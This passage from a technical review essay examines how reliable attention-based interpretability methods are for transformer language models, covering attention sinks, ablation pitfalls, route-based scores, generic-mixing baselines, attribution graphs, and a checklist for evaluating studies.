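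In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why training favours attention sinks. If every head in every layer mixed in a little of every position, the representations would grow more alike, and a change to one word would spread to all the others. A sink limits this mixing by letting a head stay inactive. They found stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, where over-mixing would be a bigger risk.

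A sink can distort even a simple average. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight fell by 87% between distances of 5 and 95 tokens. At 100 tokens, it jumped to 3.7 times the value at distance 5, because the sampled positions included the sink at the start of the text. They excluded that distance, but an analyst who didn't know about sinks might have reported that the model suddenly attends more to distant context.

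Scores that include the value vector avoid most of this problem, but discarding the first token altogether would still be a mistake. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found three heads in GPT-2's early layers that bring in information about position by attending to the first token. Knockouts can also mislead, because if the first token receives 0.9 of a head's attention weight, blocking it multiplies every other weight by ten and turns an inactive head into an active one.

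### When a position no longer stands for its word

Jain and Wallace observed that hidden states in a single recurrent layer take in information from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured the same problem across the layers of BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each representation. A token's contribution to the representation at its own position shrank with depth, which makes attention in the upper layers harder to attribute to particular words.

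The same paper shows that even a single Transformer head can produce one output from many sets of weights. Suppose that a head draws on $n$ positions and its value vectors have $d_v$ entries. Adding a change $u_j$ to each weight leaves the output as it was if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j v_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j = 0$$

Different attention weights can give the same output. A change to the weights on $n$ tokens leaves a head's output the same if it keeps all $d_v$ entries of the output fixed and the weights still sum to 1. These conditions are $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent changes satisfy them. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a 300-token passage allows at least 235 such changes. For example, if three tokens have the one-entry value vectors 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 2.

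The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter also applies here, since the head's queries and keys may be unable to produce the alternative weights. The analyst can also record the weights the head actually used. The result matters when someone claims that the output would have been different if the head had attended elsewhere.

The loss of token identity is also only partial. Brunner and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the original token from its representation, and although accuracy fell with depth, the tokens remained largely identifiable. Methods such as rollout address the remaining loss by tracing mixtures back to the input, but they introduce errors of their own. Intervening on the input instead avoids having to assign deep positions to words.

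### How removal misleads

Interventions are the usual standard for checking a map, but they can mislead, partly because they create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model kept its answer when only "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This does not show that "did" was the important word in the original question.

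The choice of substitute matters for the same reason. Dangal and Shakya replaced prepositions with line breaks, which they acknowledge can carry meaning too. Repeating one of their experiments with the same settings changed the average effects by up to a factor of two, because the sampled texts differed.

Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because other heads may compensate when it is disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model writes "Mary", and a few heads in the later layers copy the name to the end. When the researchers disabled these heads, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over.

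Disabling the main heads and their substitutes together would reveal what they do, but removing many parts at once causes its own problems, as the head masking in Whisper showed. It is better to intervene in both directions. If blocking a route spoils a correct answer and restoring that route alone repairs a wrong one, compensation by other heads can't easily explain both results.

### One strong route to the answer

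The best recent evidence in favour of attention weights comes from the single-route score of Jin and colleagues, called RIFT, which ignores value vectors. It treats a decoder as an electrical network. The connection from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$ has a conductance that averages attention with the residual connection, and a token's score depends on the route to the answer with the least total resistance:

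$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A^{\ell}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\right), \qquad \mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \left(\min_{\text{routes}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\bar A^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the attention weight averaged over heads, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the route stays at the same position and 0 if it moves. Staying adds a penalty of between 1 and 2 per layer. Moving through an attention weight of 0.4 adds 5, and moving through one of 0.02 adds 100, so a single small weight gives the whole route a large penalty.

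On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the method ranked the answer word first among 12 candidates in 55 of 64 cases for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama. Rollout and the other standard scores did so in at most 13 cases. One of them, attention flow, treats weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each token to the answer. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the tokens in the order they appeared.

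Jin and colleagues had expected that a score adding up all routes would work, but it failed in their exploratory tests. They froze the code, the sample sizes and the rule for success before running the final comparison on new prompts, which makes its result more credible than most in this area.

We can learn less from the RIFT score than the result might suggest. Much of its success comes from separating relevant words from filler. In the artificial tasks, marking only the tokens of the relevant records would give a correlation of 0.65–0.70 with the measured effects, more than RIFT's 0.52–0.63. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19–0.33. The score also ignores whether replacing a token helps or hurts the answer, and the correlation fell to 0.29–0.47 when the measured effects included this distinction. Nearly all of these tasks require the model to find one item in the text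 and copy it, which is where attention weights should work best.

### Mixing that would happen in any text

A map may correctly show that one word contributed to another, but if the head mixes those two words the same way wherever they occur, we learn nothing from the map about this particular text. Adler and colleagues tried to separate this generic mixing from mixing that depends on the context.

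They ran each model over a large collection of text and recorded, for every head, the average attention $W_{st}$ that word $s$ gives to word $t$ when both are present, and the average value vector $\mu_t$ of word $t$. For a new text they rescale these averages to sum to one and predict what the head will add to the representation. With each word occurring once, the prediction $\hat z$ and its distance $D$ from the real output $z$ are:

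$$\hat A_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat z = \sum_t \hat A_{st}\,\mu_t, \qquad D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat z)$$

If "was" usually gives 0.2 of its attention to "October" and 0.3 to itself, the predicted weights for the text "October was" are 0.4 and 0.6, because they must sum to 1. Actual weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would mean that something in this text had changed the head's behaviour.

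The table shows the average distance for four kinds of prompt and how much the model's loss rose when the researchers replaced every head's output with the predicted output. A rise of 2.36 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to about a tenth of what it was.

| Prompt | GPT-2: distance | GPT-2: loss increase | Gemma-2 2B: distance | Gemma-2 2B: loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
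| Random tokens with a repeated sequence | 0.46 | 9.19 | 0.54 | 14.01 |
| Five examples of a task, then a query | 0.37 | 9.90 | 0.50 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary text | 0.29 | 2.36 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens, no repetition | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 2.00 |

On ordinary text, a head's output in GPT-2 has an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the generic prediction. That probably overstates how much of the output is generic, because the outputs share a large common component. The loss after replacing all heads at once shows that the remaining part still matters a great deal, though this replacement also gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

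The distance isn't a reliable measure of useful context either, because unusual words alone seem to produce unusual mixing. In GPT-2, the distance is the same for random tokens as for ordinary text, even though removing the context-specific part of the mixing slightly improved predictions on random tokens.

Generic mixing also matters. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their average output departs from the generic prediction. Heads that always attend to the previous token ranked near the bottom, but they supply the information that induction heads, which ranked near the top, use to continue a repeated sequence. A map of only the surprising connections would leave out half of this mechanism. The generic prediction is most useful as a baseline, so that researchers don't mistake an ordinary connection for evidence about a particular text.

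### More attention, no better prediction

Dangal and Shakya tested whether raising attention to useful positions helps a model that neglects them. They used function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), which may gather context and pass it on. In one test, they replaced these tokens with line breaks and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. In another, they added a bonus to the attention scores of all function tokens in every head and layer. In a third, a text contained four made-up names and the model had to rank the right one highest.

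| | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens | 91.8% | 89.7% | 81.7% |
| Distances where losing prepositions did more damage | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Effect of extra attention on predictions | None | None | Mixed, about zero overall |
| Right name ranked highest, 80 tokens back | 10.0% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

The prepositions clearly matter more in OPT than in GPT-2 or LLaMA, so we can't assume that a finding about function tokens in one model holds for Transformers in general. Dangal and Shakya link the difference to how models encode position. OPT and GPT-2 learn a vector for each absolute position, while LLaMA builds relative distance into the attention scores. This is only a guess, because the three models also differ in depth and size, and GPT-2 doesn't follow OPT's pattern even though it also learns absolute positions.

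At the strongest setting, the average attention weight on function tokens did rise, by 16–24%. But this was checked only at a distance of 5 tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40–90. In two runs on the larger LLaMA-3.2-3B, the extra attention seemed to do harm.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what the model has computed at their positions, not through the attention they receive. I don't think the two can be separated, because what the model computes at one position reaches others only through attention. Their experiment shows that uniformly increasing attention to these tokens doesn't help. Showing that the existing attention is unnecessary would require reducing it or knocking it out.

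In their figures, the model that loses the most attention with distance retrieves worst and the one that loses the least retrieves best. This is what the fall in attention would predict, although they say retrieval runs opposite to that prediction. Model size may explain the pattern, since GPT-2 is about a tenth as large as the other two. Within LLaMA and OPT, retrieval improved with distance while attention fell, but the distance between the competing names also changed.

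### What the positions carried

Even a map that passes every test so far shows only where the information came from. Adler and colleagues gave GPT-2 several examples of countries paired with their capitals. They took what certain heads added at the final colon, subtracted what those heads usually add at a colon, and inserted the result into prompts that had no examples. GPT-2 then named a capital city for all 120 queries, but almost never the right one, so the heads had carried something like "answer with a capital".

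In Gemma-2 2B, a vector built in a similar way from a different selection of heads gave the right capital for 91% of queries. A map for either model could show the same connections from the examples to the colon, so a reader couldn't tell from it that one vector only set the kind of answer while the other let the model find the right answer.

Tracking how information mixes across positions also leaves out what the feed-forward layers compute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution graphs, introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces the feed-forward layers with a network of features, units that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea, and traces how features strengthen or weaken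 one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

A context-mixing map of that sentence would correctly highlight "Dallas" and "capital", but it would omit "Texas" because that word isn't in the text. Someone trying to fix a wrong answer would need to know whether the model had failed to recall the state or failed to find its capital, and the map would not show this.

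Researchers can combine position maps with other methods. Once a map has narrowed the search to a few positions and layers, they can decode or replace the representations there, as they did with two-step questions. For some purposes, knowing the position is enough. For example, if an answer depended on an outdated document, removing the document is a sensible fix regardless of which features it activated.

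### Why the head attended there

Attribution graphs can show what information moved between positions, but they don't explain why the attention heads attended to those positions. This is because the method records the attention weights from one run of the model and holds them fixed so that the contributions of features add up.

This matters most when the main part of the task is choosing which position to attend to. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model continues with "Sally". A graph with fixed attention correctly traces the second "Sally" back to the first, but it doesn't explain why the model attended there and not to some other name. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, a graph may show that the letter came from option B without showing how the model selected B.

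Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Queries and keys are linear in the representations, so if each representation is a sum of features with strength $f$ and direction $d$, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\;\, d_a\, W_Q W_K^{\top} d_b^{\top}$$

Splitting an attention score into terms for pairs of features leaves out normalisation and whatever the features fail to capture. Each term shows how much a pair raises or lowers the score, with one feature at the position being updated and the other at a position it might draw on. In the multiple-choice case, features for giving an answer match features that mark an option as correct. The researchers can then ask what earlier computation produced those features.

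The sum explains an attention score but doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on every competing score in the softmax. A head may attend to option B because B scored high or because all the others scored low.

A full explanation has to cover which positions the model mixes, what content moves between them, and why attention picks those positions. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which suggests that a full explanation is hard to produce. A context-mixing score takes much less work and applies to any prompt, which is a good reason to use it first.

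### Why training produced the habit

Even with positions, content and attention all explained, we would know how the model produced this output but not why it learned to work that way. Tracking a measurement through training can at least give a date. Adler and colleagues applied their generic prediction to saved versions of Pythia at three sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For roughly the first 100 training steps, replacing attention with the prediction made almost no difference, although the models had already learned a lot about which words are common and which occur together. (The replacement covered the 1,000 most frequent tokens, about 65% of the text.)

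Attention began to depend on the context at about step 128, and the change sped up around steps 1,000 to 2,000, as heads for continuing repeated sequences appeared. The change came after the same amount of training text at all three model sizes, which suggests that the data matters more than the number of parameters. But this timing doesn't show which data matters. To find that out, researchers have to retrain a model on altered text, as in the experiments that planted a shortcut.

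This is feasible for a small model and rarely possible for a large one. The lack of a training history is a weaker objection than the others, though, because many repairs don't require that history. Someone who finds that a translation model doesn't use the pronoun can add training examples whose correct translation depends on it, without knowing which sentences produced the stereotype.

### Checks to look for in a study

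Some of these problems are easy to detect from a paper's methods, and a reader can reasonably expect the following:

- **A simple rival.** The score should beat one that ranks tokens by position alone, and one that uses what the head does with the same words in other texts. In a decoder, the first of these comparisons would have exposed rollout and attention flow immediately.
- **Separate figures for special tokens.** The first token, separators and punctuation can dominate an average. Their value vectors show whether the weight on them carries anything.
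- **An intervention on the same examples, with a control.** Blocking the highlighted positions should change the output more than blocking others that receive the same total attention. The substitutes should be natural ones, at least two per token, so that the noise is visible. If the result is null, the study should also block several layers together.
- **Failures as well as successes.** A study of correct outputs alone can't show what goes wrong in the others. To claim that a missing contribution caused an error, researchers need to restore it and see whether the output becomes correct.
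- **A second measure and a second model family.** The conflicting translation results show the need for a second measure on the same outputs. The function-token results would have looked general if the researchers had tested only OPT.
- **A rule for success fixed in advance.** With many layers, heads and scores to choose from, some combination will look good by chance.
- **A claim that matches the measurement.** Evidence about where information came from supports a statement about positions. A statement about what the model inferred, or why it attended there, needs evidence about content or about queries and keys.
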